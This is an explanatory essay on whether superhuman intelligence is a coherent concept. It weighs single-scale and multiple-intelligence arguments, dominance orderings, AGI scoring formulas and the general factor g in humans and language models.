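# Is Superhuman Intelligence a Coherent Idea?

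## What the dispute is about

Superhuman intelligence is the ability to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks of interest. Most people who write about it mean future AI systems, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence and Meta's Superintelligence Labs are named after the goal. Some critics think the idea is fundamentally confused. They argue that minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, or that humans have already crossed the only threshold of understanding that matters, or that a machine built from human concepts can't get far beyond them. Others, including people who expect such machines to arrive suddenly, reply that none of this prevents a machine from outperforming people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

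In 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, expressed the doubt briefly. The commenter, most likely Alexander Kruel, a German critic who posted on the site as XiXiDu, declined to bet money on a "god-like intelligence" that was about to "bootstrap itself out of the anthropocentric coding it emerged from". To bootstrap here means to rise by one's own efforts, as a program would if it kept rewriting itself into a better one. The "anthropocentric coding" is presumably the human concepts and methods that its makers put into it. The same year, Kruel asked the site's readers what evidence supported their warnings about superhuman AI, and drew more than 500 replies.

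The exchange began with a post titled *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, which passed on a review of *Zendegi* (2010), a novel by the Australian science fiction writer Greg Egan. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the novel, a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" plans to build an AI that will design a better successor, which will design a better one still, until "within weeks — perhaps within hours" a being of "truly God-like powers" emerges. A billionaire gives the project his fortune in the hope of immortality but dies disappointed, and the project turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The reviewer read the project's name as a play on Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI", and found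 the joke ironic because Yudkowsky had called an earlier Egan novel the best science fiction book ever written.

Satire doesn't settle the question, since a fundraiser can swindle a donor over a machine that is possible. Kruel's comment did give reasons. Kruel argued that scientific progress is closer to evolution than to deliberate design, so nobody can tell in advance which line of thought will succeed, and a tidy, single-minded problem solver may miss what a noisier human mind stumbles upon. One of Kruel's examples was that pigeons beat people at the Monty Hall problem. In this game, a prize sits behind one of three doors, and the host opens an empty door that the player did not pick. Switching to the other closed door wins two times in three, but many people refuse to switch. The example also supports the opposite view, because a simpler learner beats humans at a well-defined task. Kruel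 conceded something close to this, saying that once people have learned about a particular problem, there may be a better way to solve it than the human mind.

That remark involves three separate questions. Kruel called the idea of superhuman intelligence "not as clear as it is portrayed here", which is a complaint about meaning. The doubt that a "god-like" mind could come out of human coding is about what is possible, and the words "about to" concern speed. A person could find the idea clear, think such a mind possible, and still expect it to take centuries.

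### Definitions of the target

People had been speculating about self-improving machines in technical terms for 45 years when Egan mocked the idea. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published a paper on what he called an "ultraintelligent machine". He meant a machine that could "far surpass" every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, and he argued that it could design even better machines.

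The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the definitions that most later writers use. According to LessWrong's reference page *Superintelligence*, he described a superintelligence in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, defines it more loosely as any intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest".

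The differences are small, but they matter for the objections. Under Good's definition, a machine would not qualify if even one clever person could match it at one intellectual activity. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, and "of interest" leaves open who chooses the domains. Neither man specified how large a margin "far" or "greatly" requires, so the idea is vague in the way "tall" and "rich" are, but it still has clear cases. Both definitions compare the machine with humans activity by activity, without relying on a score, and for many activities the comparison could be checked with a contest.

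Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence might take. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. His standard example is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, running on quick hardware. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The physical gap that makes this imaginable is wide: neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. (A cycle does far less than a brain does in the same fraction of a second, so the ratio is no measure of how much faster a machine would think.)

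A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing thinker or institution across many general fields. Its members don't have to be cleverer than people. Companies and scientific communities are early, weak versions of one.

*Quality superintelligence* is harder to define. Bostrom meant a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter in kind, and he explained it by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee could not learn algebra even if it had more time. Similarly, a mind qualitatively superior to ours would understand things that no amount of extra time or memory would let a human understand. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

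An objection to one of these forms of superintelligence may not apply to the others. Suppose someone proved that no possible mind can understand anything that a patient human with a notebook could not. That would rule out quality superintelligence, in the sense just given, but not the emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon or a million copies of it working together.

### What "incoherent" can mean

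Critics call the idea of superhuman intelligence meaningless, confused or nonsensical, and the psychologist Steven Pinker calls it incoherent. These can be quite different criticisms.

One charge is that the phrase "superhuman intelligence" has no definite meaning. If someone says that Norway outranks Peru but cannot say whether they mean in area or income, there is nothing to agree or disagree with. Kelly (2017), a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes this charge explicitly, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept" because intelligence is not a single dimension. The essayist Venkatesh Rao goes further. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he groups "general intelligence" with "sentience" and "consciousness" and calls them all "philosophical nonsense", a label he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Rao grants that the terms point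 to something real, but objects that they do so in such an ill-posed way that sentences built from them can read smoothly and still mean nothing.

A milder version of this charge is that "intelligence" has too many meanings and writers slide between them. Vinding (2018) argues in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that most talk of superintelligence is "conceptually confused" because it conflates a set of cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals in general. A program might beat every human at tests of reasoning and still fail to run a shop at a profit, since that also takes money, suppliers and local knowledge. Inferring the second ability from the first therefore needs further argument. But this confusion is a fault in particular arguments, and a careful writer can repair it by picking one meaning and keeping to it.

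An idea can also be incoherent because it contradicts itself. People can see that there are no square circles because they know what "square" and "circle" mean. Similarly, no computer program can correctly predict what every other program will do. Someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict the second program's own behavior and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong. If "god-like" means being such a predictor, no computer program can be god-like. But Good and Bostrom required only that a machine do better than humans, who cannot predict every program either.

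Another kind of impossibility is physical. A design for a perpetual motion machine can be logically consistent, but the laws of thermodynamics rule the machine out, and people had to discover those laws by observing the world. Some doubts about superhuman intelligence are of this kind, though people often call them doubts about coherence. Kelly's denial that intelligence can expand without limit, for example, is a claim about how the world happens to be, so evidence could count for or against it.

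Each charge needs a different kind of answer. A definition or an agreed test answers the charge that the phrase is empty, and one consistent description answers the charge that it is contradictory. Whether anybody could build a superhuman intelligence depends on facts about physics, brains and computers, which a definition cannot supply. A critic who says that such a thing cannot exist must also have some idea of what it is, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its name means nothing. Kelly makes both complaints. The charitable reading is that he makes them in sequence, arguing first that the phrase has no meaning as it stands, and then that if its users give it one, the evidence will still be missing.

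### How the sceptical arguments fit together

Sceptics rely mainly on three arguments. The no-single-scale argument is that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, so no single scale ranks every mind against every other. Egan's threshold claim, made in an interview, is that all beings who have mastered abstract reasoning can understand the same things, given enough time and notes. The human-origins argument, made in Kruel's comment, is that a mind built from human concepts, data and tests cannot improve itself far beyond them.

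None of these claims entails another. Even if minds could be ranked on a single scale, such as speed, Egan could still be right that they can all eventually understand the same things. Abilities might also be too varied to rank even if some alien mind could grasp truths that no human ever could. The human-origins argument concerns only ancestry, so it could hold for every machine trained on human writing and fail for an alien mind with no human origins.

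The two arguments are also in tension with each other. Egan's claim depends on humans being fully general thinkers who already have the tools that any reasoner needs. Kelly's second "heresy", directly after his denial that intelligence is a single dimension, is that "humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs". If both men mean the same thing by "general", one of them is wrong, but they may not. Egan is talking about what a person could come to understand with unlimited patience, and a defender of Kelly could say that Kelly is talking about the mix of strengths and weaknesses that people actually have. A mind can be general in the first sense and still be uneven in its abilities. Anyone who uses both arguments has to draw that distinction, but then Kelly's point no longer counts against the idea of a machine that is better than humans at almost everything.

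The threshold claim also conflicts with the human-origins argument. Kruel saw human concepts as a confinement that a machine would have to escape. If Egan is right, human methods of reasoning are already sufficient for anything that any mind can understand, so a machine that inherits them lacks nothing essential and has nothing to escape. Kruel nonetheless wrote in the comment that Egan "may very well be right". Both positions lead to the conclusion that a god-like mind is not on its way, but they start from opposite estimates of human thought.

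One can also reject the single scale without calling anything meaningless. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against "linear models" of intelligence and expect AI systems to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. This prediction makes sense only if it is meaningful to call a system superhuman in a particular domain, so their objection is to combining the domains into one overall measure.

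### Turing machines and universality

Egan's claim relies on an idea from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing wanted to define precisely what it is to calculate by following fixed rules. He took as his model a human clerk working with pencil and paper, and reduced the clerk to an imaginary device. The device has a tape divided into cells, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that looks at one cell at a time. At any moment it is in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules specifies what the device does in each state for each symbol under the head. It either stops or writes in the cell, moves left or right, and enters a specified state.

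The device needs two rules to add one to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If the cell holds a 1, the device changes it to 0, moves one cell left and applies the rules again. If the cell holds a 0 or is blank, the device writes a 1 and stops. With 1011 (eleven) on the tape, it changes the last two digits to 0s and the next one to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

This device can only add one. Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. A rule table is a finite list, so it can be written in code on a tape. Turing designed a machine that reads a coded table, followed by some input, and then does step by step what the machine described there would have done. At each step, it finds the rule that applies, makes the change, and keeps track of the imitated machine's state. This is a *universal* Turing machine. To give it a new job, one changes only what is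 on the tape, and computers run different programs on the same principle.

Turing universality (often called "Turing completeness") is the capacity to carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages have it, and so do some very simple systems, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A person with enough paper and time has it too, because they can follow a table of rules by hand.

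The condition about time and memory matters a great deal. A computer that runs a billion times slower than another can still finish any job the faster one can, but a one-second job will take it about 32 years. Every real computer and brain has finite storage, unlike Turing's machine with its endless tape, so it is universal only as long as someone keeps supplying it with disks or notebooks. A universal machine also needs the right program. Some program would make it play chess better than any human, but its owner cannot get it to do so without that program.

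## Ranking minds on a single scale

To call one mind smarter than another seems to treat smartness as a quantity, like weight, of which a mind can have more or less. The no-single-scale argument denies that there is any such quantity:

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. No non-arbitrary weighting combines them into one overall amount.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.

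Even if intelligence consists of many abilities, it may still be possible to rank minds on a single scale. Boxes have a length, a width and a height, but people can rank them by volume, which is the product of the three. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on there being no similar formula for intelligence. Sceptics also assume, though they rarely say so, that one mind can be smarter than another only if a single scale ranks them both.

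### Kelly's missing ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly objects to graphs that show intelligence as a line rising from small animals to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels. He asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla, a squirrel and a blue whale, since nobody has a measure that does so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that a mind combines many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale.

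Kelly argues partly by comparison with evolution. People used to picture evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, but every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so Kelly counts bacteria and cockroaches as equally evolved. He thinks the ladder of intelligence is the same mistake. But species that are equally evolved in this sense can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and tortoises can be on speed. The comparison therefore removes one bad reason for believing in a ladder of intelligence without showing that there is none.

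Separately from his point about meaning, Kelly predicts that an all-purpose mind will resemble a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs and best at none, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. Machines as a class outdo human bodies at running, lifting and cutting, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He likewise expects that AI systems will surpass people at many kinds of thinking but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

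Trade-offs of this kind are sharpest when resources are fixed. A designer with a given amount of steel has to choose between a better blade and a better corkscrew, but a designer with ten times as much can improve both. A superhuman machine would also only have to beat humans, not the best specialised machine for each job, and it could pass each job to a specialised program. Kelly's maxim is a reason to expect some of a machine's abilities to be much stronger than others, but not to expect the weakest to stay below human level.

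### Strange intelligence and rival scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful defense of the premise about weighting. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to sort all possible tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on each and choose a formula for combining the results. The facts about a mind don't settle any of these choices. They argue that if one way of making them, "Model X", gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

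*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) compares ways of combining test scores into one measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with about the range and level of human abilities. It uses the scores Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, in ten areas borrowed from human intelligence testing, with 100% as the human standard. GPT-5 got 100% in mathematics, 30% for speed and 0% for storing long-term memories. The ordinary average of the ten scores is 58%. Fourati recalculated it with formulas that let strengths make up for weaknesses less and less, and got 50%, 16% and 0%.

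The 16% is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A score of zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. If the memory score were 30% instead of 0%, the ordinary average would rise only to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise to about 55%. Newer models have different scores, but the choice of formula matters for any profile this uneven. Fourati prefers to average across the whole range of formulas, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, and grants that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

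Chilson and Schwitzgebel also criticise "human level" as a mark on the scale. They argue that it shifts, since people regarded chess as a peak of intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours what our species happens to be good at. They ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, aren't the standard. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a dolphin that judged us by tasks such as echolocation would think us very limited.

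The two philosophers classify intelligences by their similarity to ours instead of ranking them on a single scale. An intelligence is "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as we do, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. Octopuses are stranger than dogs, and AI systems are stranger still, since they share neither our bodies nor our evolutionary history. A strange intelligence may combine great insight with errors that hardly any human would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

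If abilities are separate, an absurd mistake shows only that an AI system has a specific weakness, as humans do with optical illusions. It doesn't show that the system is far below us, as it would if minds could be ranked on a single scale. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

### Orderings and dominance

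A single scale is what mathematicians call a total order, or a total preorder if different minds can tie. For any two minds, either one ranks higher or they tie. The ranking is also consistent, so if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. A partial order is consistent in the same way but can leave some pairs unranked. In ancestry, for example, your grandmother comes before your mother, who comes before you, but neither you nor your cousin comes before the other.

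Suppose three minds, A, B and C, take tests on three tasks. The last two columns show their overall scores under two sets of weights.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 9.5 | 9 | 7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

A beats B by 7.0 to 5.2 if Task 1 counts most, but B beats A by 6.8 to 4.6 if Task 2 does. Equal weights may look neutral, but the result still depends on how the tasks are divided. With the original tasks, B wins by 6.0 to about 5.7. If the examiners split Task 1 into two tasks and each mind gets its old score on both, equal weights on the four tasks make A the winner by 6.5 to 5.5, although neither mind has changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there is no definitive way to divide up tasks is therefore as serious as their complaint about weights.

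C ranks first under any positive weights. It leads A by 0.5 on Task 1, 6 on Task 2 and 2 on Task 3, and it leads B by 5.5, 1 and 1. Since every lead is positive, their weighted sum is positive too. C *dominates* A and B, which means that it does at least as well as each of them on every task considered and better on some. Dominance yields a partial order, which here places C above A and B but leaves those two unranked relative to each other.

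In Fourati's figures, for example, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten areas and equalled it in the other three. The formulas give GPT-5 very different overall scores, but none of them ranks GPT-4 higher.

Dominance also avoids a technical difficulty about units. Some abilities have a natural measure, such as seconds, while for others, such as writing essays, a judge may only be able to say which of two attempts is better. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that several plausible requirements on an overall ranking cannot all hold when such measures are combined. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement, and so does not show that many concepts with several dimensions lack overall comparisons. Dominance avoids the difficulty whether or not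 they are right, because it uses only the order of the minds on each task and doesn't combine measures across tasks.

Philosophers call the underlying principle Strong Pareto. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz state it for value: if one thing is better than another on some dimension and at least as good on every other, it is better overall. They defend the principle against recent counterexamples and treat it as the starting point for any systematic account of what "better overall" means.

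### From "no single scale" to "no superhuman mind"

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Felten left the first claim open but rejected the second, arguing that one mind can dominate another by being better on every dimension. Playing center field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills, yet every major league center fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because each is far superior in every one of these skills. Felten added that all five of Kelly's "heresies" could be true and a superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform us.

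In March 2017, Garfinkel and colleagues made a similar point in a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume, people differ greatly in all three, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure size. On this argument, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. But a cargo ship is already taller, heavier and greater in volume than any human, so we can call it larger without deciding how much height counts against weight.

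The parody uses the same form of argument as the case against a single scale and reaches a false conclusion from similar premises. This shows that the form is invalid, but not that intelligence is like size. Size has only a few ordinary, familiar measures, and a ship exceeds a human on all of them. A sceptic can accept the parody's point and still doubt that any machine will ever exceed us in intelligence the way a ship exceeds us in size.

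Many everyday comparisons have several dimensions and no agreed formula for combining them. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss "healthy", which depends on the heart, muscles and bones, and freedom from disease, among other things. Suppose Bill has great muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Now imagine a long row of women called Suzy, all with somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, and each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy has a worse heart than Bill and is plainly less healthy than he is, while the last has a much better heart and is plainly at least as healthy. But there is no clear point in the row at which the Suzys become at least as healthy as Bill.

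D'Ambrosio and Hedden think there are often several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions, and a comparison is vague where these give different answers. Some philosophers hold instead that in the disputed cases neither person is at least as healthy as the other. On both views, the comparison has a definite answer in clear cases. If "smarter" works the same way, it is unclear or false that A is smarter than B, but C is smarter than both. So the premise about weighting supports only a weaker conclusion than Kelly's, that for some possible minds there is no definite answer to whether they are smarter than humans.

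Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, but they don't insist on a single scale of intelligence. On the book's website, their answer to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* (a scalar is a single number) begins with "No." They accept that extra computing hardware won't always make an AI smarter and that abilities can plateau. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and humans still far outdo chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

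Giving up a single scale also means giving up some common claims that depend on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially must have intelligence on its vertical axis. Even a perfect ranking of minds would not be enough for such a graph. Hedden and Nebel explain that "twice as much" makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, such as mass but not temperature in Celsius. So "a thousand times smarter than Einstein" is meaningless until someone names a quantity, such as speed or the number of problems solved. "Better than Einstein at physics, mathematics and persuading presidents" needs no such quantity. Without a single scale, there is also no exact moment when AI reaches "human level". Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension after another.

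### The task that humans win

Center field is a convenient example because the game determines which skills count. A reader made this objection in a comment on Felten's post, and asked whether we understand the component skills of intelligence as well as we understand those of a center fielder. The objection is serious because dominance always depends on a list of tasks, and adding a single task can end it.

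Suppose there is a fourth task, on which A scores 3 and C scores 2. C no longer dominates A, but most ways of weighting the tasks still favour C. If the other three tasks count equally with one another, A wins only when the fourth carries more than about 74% of the total weight. With equal weights on all four, C leads 6.9 to 5.0.

If every conceivable task counts, no mind dominates another that behaves differently. For any question the two would answer differently, a sceptic can set a test that rewards one mind's answer and penalises the other's, with no explanation and no second try. By this standard, professors don't dominate toddlers, and neither dominates a pocket calculator. The problem applies to all minds, not just machines, so anyone who wants to compare minds has to leave some tasks out.

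The better objection is about tasks that people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we will probably keep outperforming AI systems in some ways as long as they are built differently from us, so they consider a system with extreme strengths and real gaps much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a discussion of Dan Reeves's AGI Friday newsletter post, *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* However skilled AI systems become, Easwaran expects them to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They may learn to work around their weaknesses, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something really big will run into things it does very badly.

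Reeves replies that such gaps eventually stop mattering, since chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few specific ways and still survive only because humans let them. This is true of some gaps but not others. A system that can't tell jokes may still design a better engine, but if it loses track of its plans every few hours, it will fail at every project that takes a month. How much a gap matters depends on whether other tasks depend on the one the machine fails, and whether it can get help. Easwaran also thinks the danger to human survival remains despite the gaps, but that it will probably look weirder than the usual picture of an AI that smoothly solves every problem.

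### Whose domains of interest?

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" already allows for part of this objection. Failing one task doesn't disqualify a machine, and neither does losing a test rigged so that a particular mind wins. The phrase refers to domains, so a machine can fail at some problem in chemistry and still be the better chemist.

Each repair brings back some of the original difficulty. Chemistry includes many tasks, so judging who is the better chemist requires weighting them. Applying "virtually all" also requires a way of counting domains, and the examiners who split Task 1 in two showed how much the result can depend on how domains are counted. These choices matter most when the contest is close. If a machine wins 95 of 100 domains by a wide margin, only a very odd way of counting would reverse the result, but if it wins 55, dividing the domains differently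 could reverse it.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to make the comparison more definite by specifying the tasks on which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be superhuman and the humans it must outperform. Their range of tasks is close to Bostrom's, covering "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", but their human benchmark is much more demanding. The machine must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster.

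The experts in this comparison have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would rise whenever people got better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine by building a copy of it and letting the copy do the work.

Whether a machine counts as superhuman could depend on who chooses the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that machines may come to excel at many of the tasks that professors and graduate students in rich Western countries pride themselves on, while still trailing people at others. Shepherds or nurses might give more weight to reading an animal's mood or calming a frightened patient, so a machine that surpassed people on the professors' list could fall short on theirs.

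This makes the idea relative to a list, but it doesn't make it incoherent. "Poisonous" is also a relative term. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, and once someone names the species, there is a fact about what a given dose will do. Similarly, there is a fact about whether a machine outperforms people at nearly all the intellectual work they are now paid to do, even if finding out takes years of testing.

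Different questions also call for different lists. An employer thinking of replacing staff needs a list of the tasks in their jobs. Someone who fears that humans could lose control of AI needs one that covers hacking, persuasion, planning and engineering, and will care little whether people still write better poems. Sceptics are right that "smarter than humans" often leaves out the most important part when it comes without a list, but the list can be supplied. The broadest claims about superhuman machines are that they would outperform humans on almost any list people might draw up.

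### Realists and pluralists

The disagreement about scales also affects what researchers expect from AI. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two outlooks as widespread and mostly unstated. *Intelligence realists* think that intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover and that systems have to different degrees. *Intelligence pluralists* think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that ranking them against one another is a mistake. These are the ends of a spectrum. A researcher may, for example, believe in one underlying capacity but still test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure that capacity as a whole.

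Realists and pluralists can disagree even about whether two minds face the same problem. A desert ant finds its way home across bare ground by tracking how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, steering by landmarks would work much better. A realist can say that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with methods suited to different conditions. A committed pluralist replies that the shared problem exists only in the observer's description. If the pluralist is right, we may not be able to compare two minds even on a single task, or say that one dominates the other.

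That claim goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who readily say that machines beat humans at particular tasks. It is also hard to defend when the result is what matters. If a pharmacist and a program both check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, it matters to patients which one misses fewer, whether or not the two are really solving the same problem.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge another problem with pure pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask instead about other properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to another. But to learn how dangerous an AI system is to humans, a pluralist has to find out what it can do better than humans, which is close to asking whether it has superhuman intelligence.

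Realists and pluralists also interpret the same results differently. As developers make models larger and train them on more data, the models' errors fall smoothly and predictably, following patterns known as scaling laws. Realists see this as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see systems getting better at the tests that people chose for them. When a model fails at long-term planning, a realist tends to assume that it lacks a component that engineers will supply, but a pluralist suspects that it is the wrong kind of system for the task.

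Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell quoted an engineer's joke that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The pairing is imperfect because Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 came out.

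The two outlooks tend to go with different fears. Realists worry about a single system that surpasses humans in general and pursues its goals in every area of life. They look for safety methods that would work everywhere, and for laws that apply to any sufficiently capable model. Pluralists worry more about particular systems in particular places, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and they favour rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, because it sorts risks by how people use a system. (The Act also has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is really a mixture.)

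These are habits of thought, and neither fear follows from the view it usually accompanies. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a scalar and still expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic. A pluralist could regard hacking, persuasion and designing viruses as unrelated skills and still fear a machine that excels at all three. Conversely, a realist who believes in one universal capacity could think that machines will not have much of it for a century.

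If a single capacity underlies all abilities, a system that improves at one kind of task should usually improve at others, and a high score in one area should predict the rest fairly well. If abilities are largely separate, a machine could become superhuman at mathematics and stay poor at running a shop. Giving many people or AI systems a wide range of tests can show which pattern is closer to the truth.

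## The general factor in people and in AI systems

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at arithmetic, memory and mental rotation. Patterns like this make the weighting problem less serious, because if the people who lead on one test usually lead on the others, most ways of weighting the tests produce nearly the same ranking. A single number can then be informative even though it isn't the whole of intelligence. Psychologists have studied this pattern in humans for more than a century. Since 2023, several groups have looked for it in language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots.

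### How to extract a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step, 0 if they show no such tendency, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. To look for a general factor, researchers give many people the same tests and tabulate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component.

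Suppose there are four tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. The researchers first rescale each test to have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread), so the total variance is 4. The component is the weighted sum with the largest variance, and here it weights the tests equally because every pair has the same correlation. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is ½. The variance of the sum is then ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5, or 62.5% of the total. The 4 comes from the tests themselves, and the 12 counts each of the six pairs in both orders. If the tests didn't correlate at all, the component would account for 25%, the same as any single test.

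If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*. At a correlation of 0.5, that share is 75% for two tests but about 54% for twelve, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, including measurement error. In the example with four tests, it attributes 50% of the variance to the common factor instead of 62.5%. Some published studies use one method and some use the other, so small differences between their percentages mean little.

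### *g* in humans

The British psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and called the general factor *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports from earlier research that the average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. That is a large share for a single factor, but at least half of the variance comes from more specific abilities and chance.

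*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites further evidence that *g* doesn't depend on one particular set of questions. People's *g* scores on independently built test batteries correlated at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Narrower abilities exist alongside *g*. The psychologist John Carroll reviewed many factor analyses and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

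Howard Gardner, another psychologist, rejected the single factor in *Frames of Mind* (1983). His theory of multiple intelligences treats linguistic, logical, spatial, musical, bodily and social abilities as largely independent. Part of his evidence was that a brain injury can destroy one ability and spare the others. But abilities that can be lost separately may still vary together across people. A car's brakes can fail while its engine still runs, yet expensive cars tend to have better brakes and engines. Gardner's stronger point is that most tests of mental ability rely on language and logic, so correlations between their scores provide little evidence about the abilities of musicians or dancers.

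The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) to treating *g* as a real thing in the mind. He accepted that the correlations are positive but argued that a first component is only one way to describe them. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had rotated the axes to run through clusters of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones, which removed *g* from the description without changing the data. But rotation doesn't remove the correlations, and if the clusters correlate with one another, *g* can be recovered as the factor they share. Gould's objection therefore counts against inferring a cause from factor analysis, but not against using *g* to summarise scores or make predictions.

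Spearman thought of *g* as a cause, a kind of mental energy that all tasks draw on. Others have identified it with the speed of mental processing or with a particular network in the brain. The *mutualism* model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains *g* without a common cause. In this model, abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up words and facts, which make the next book easier and give the child more to reason about. Over the years, abilities that started out unrelated come to correlate, and factor analysis yields *g*.

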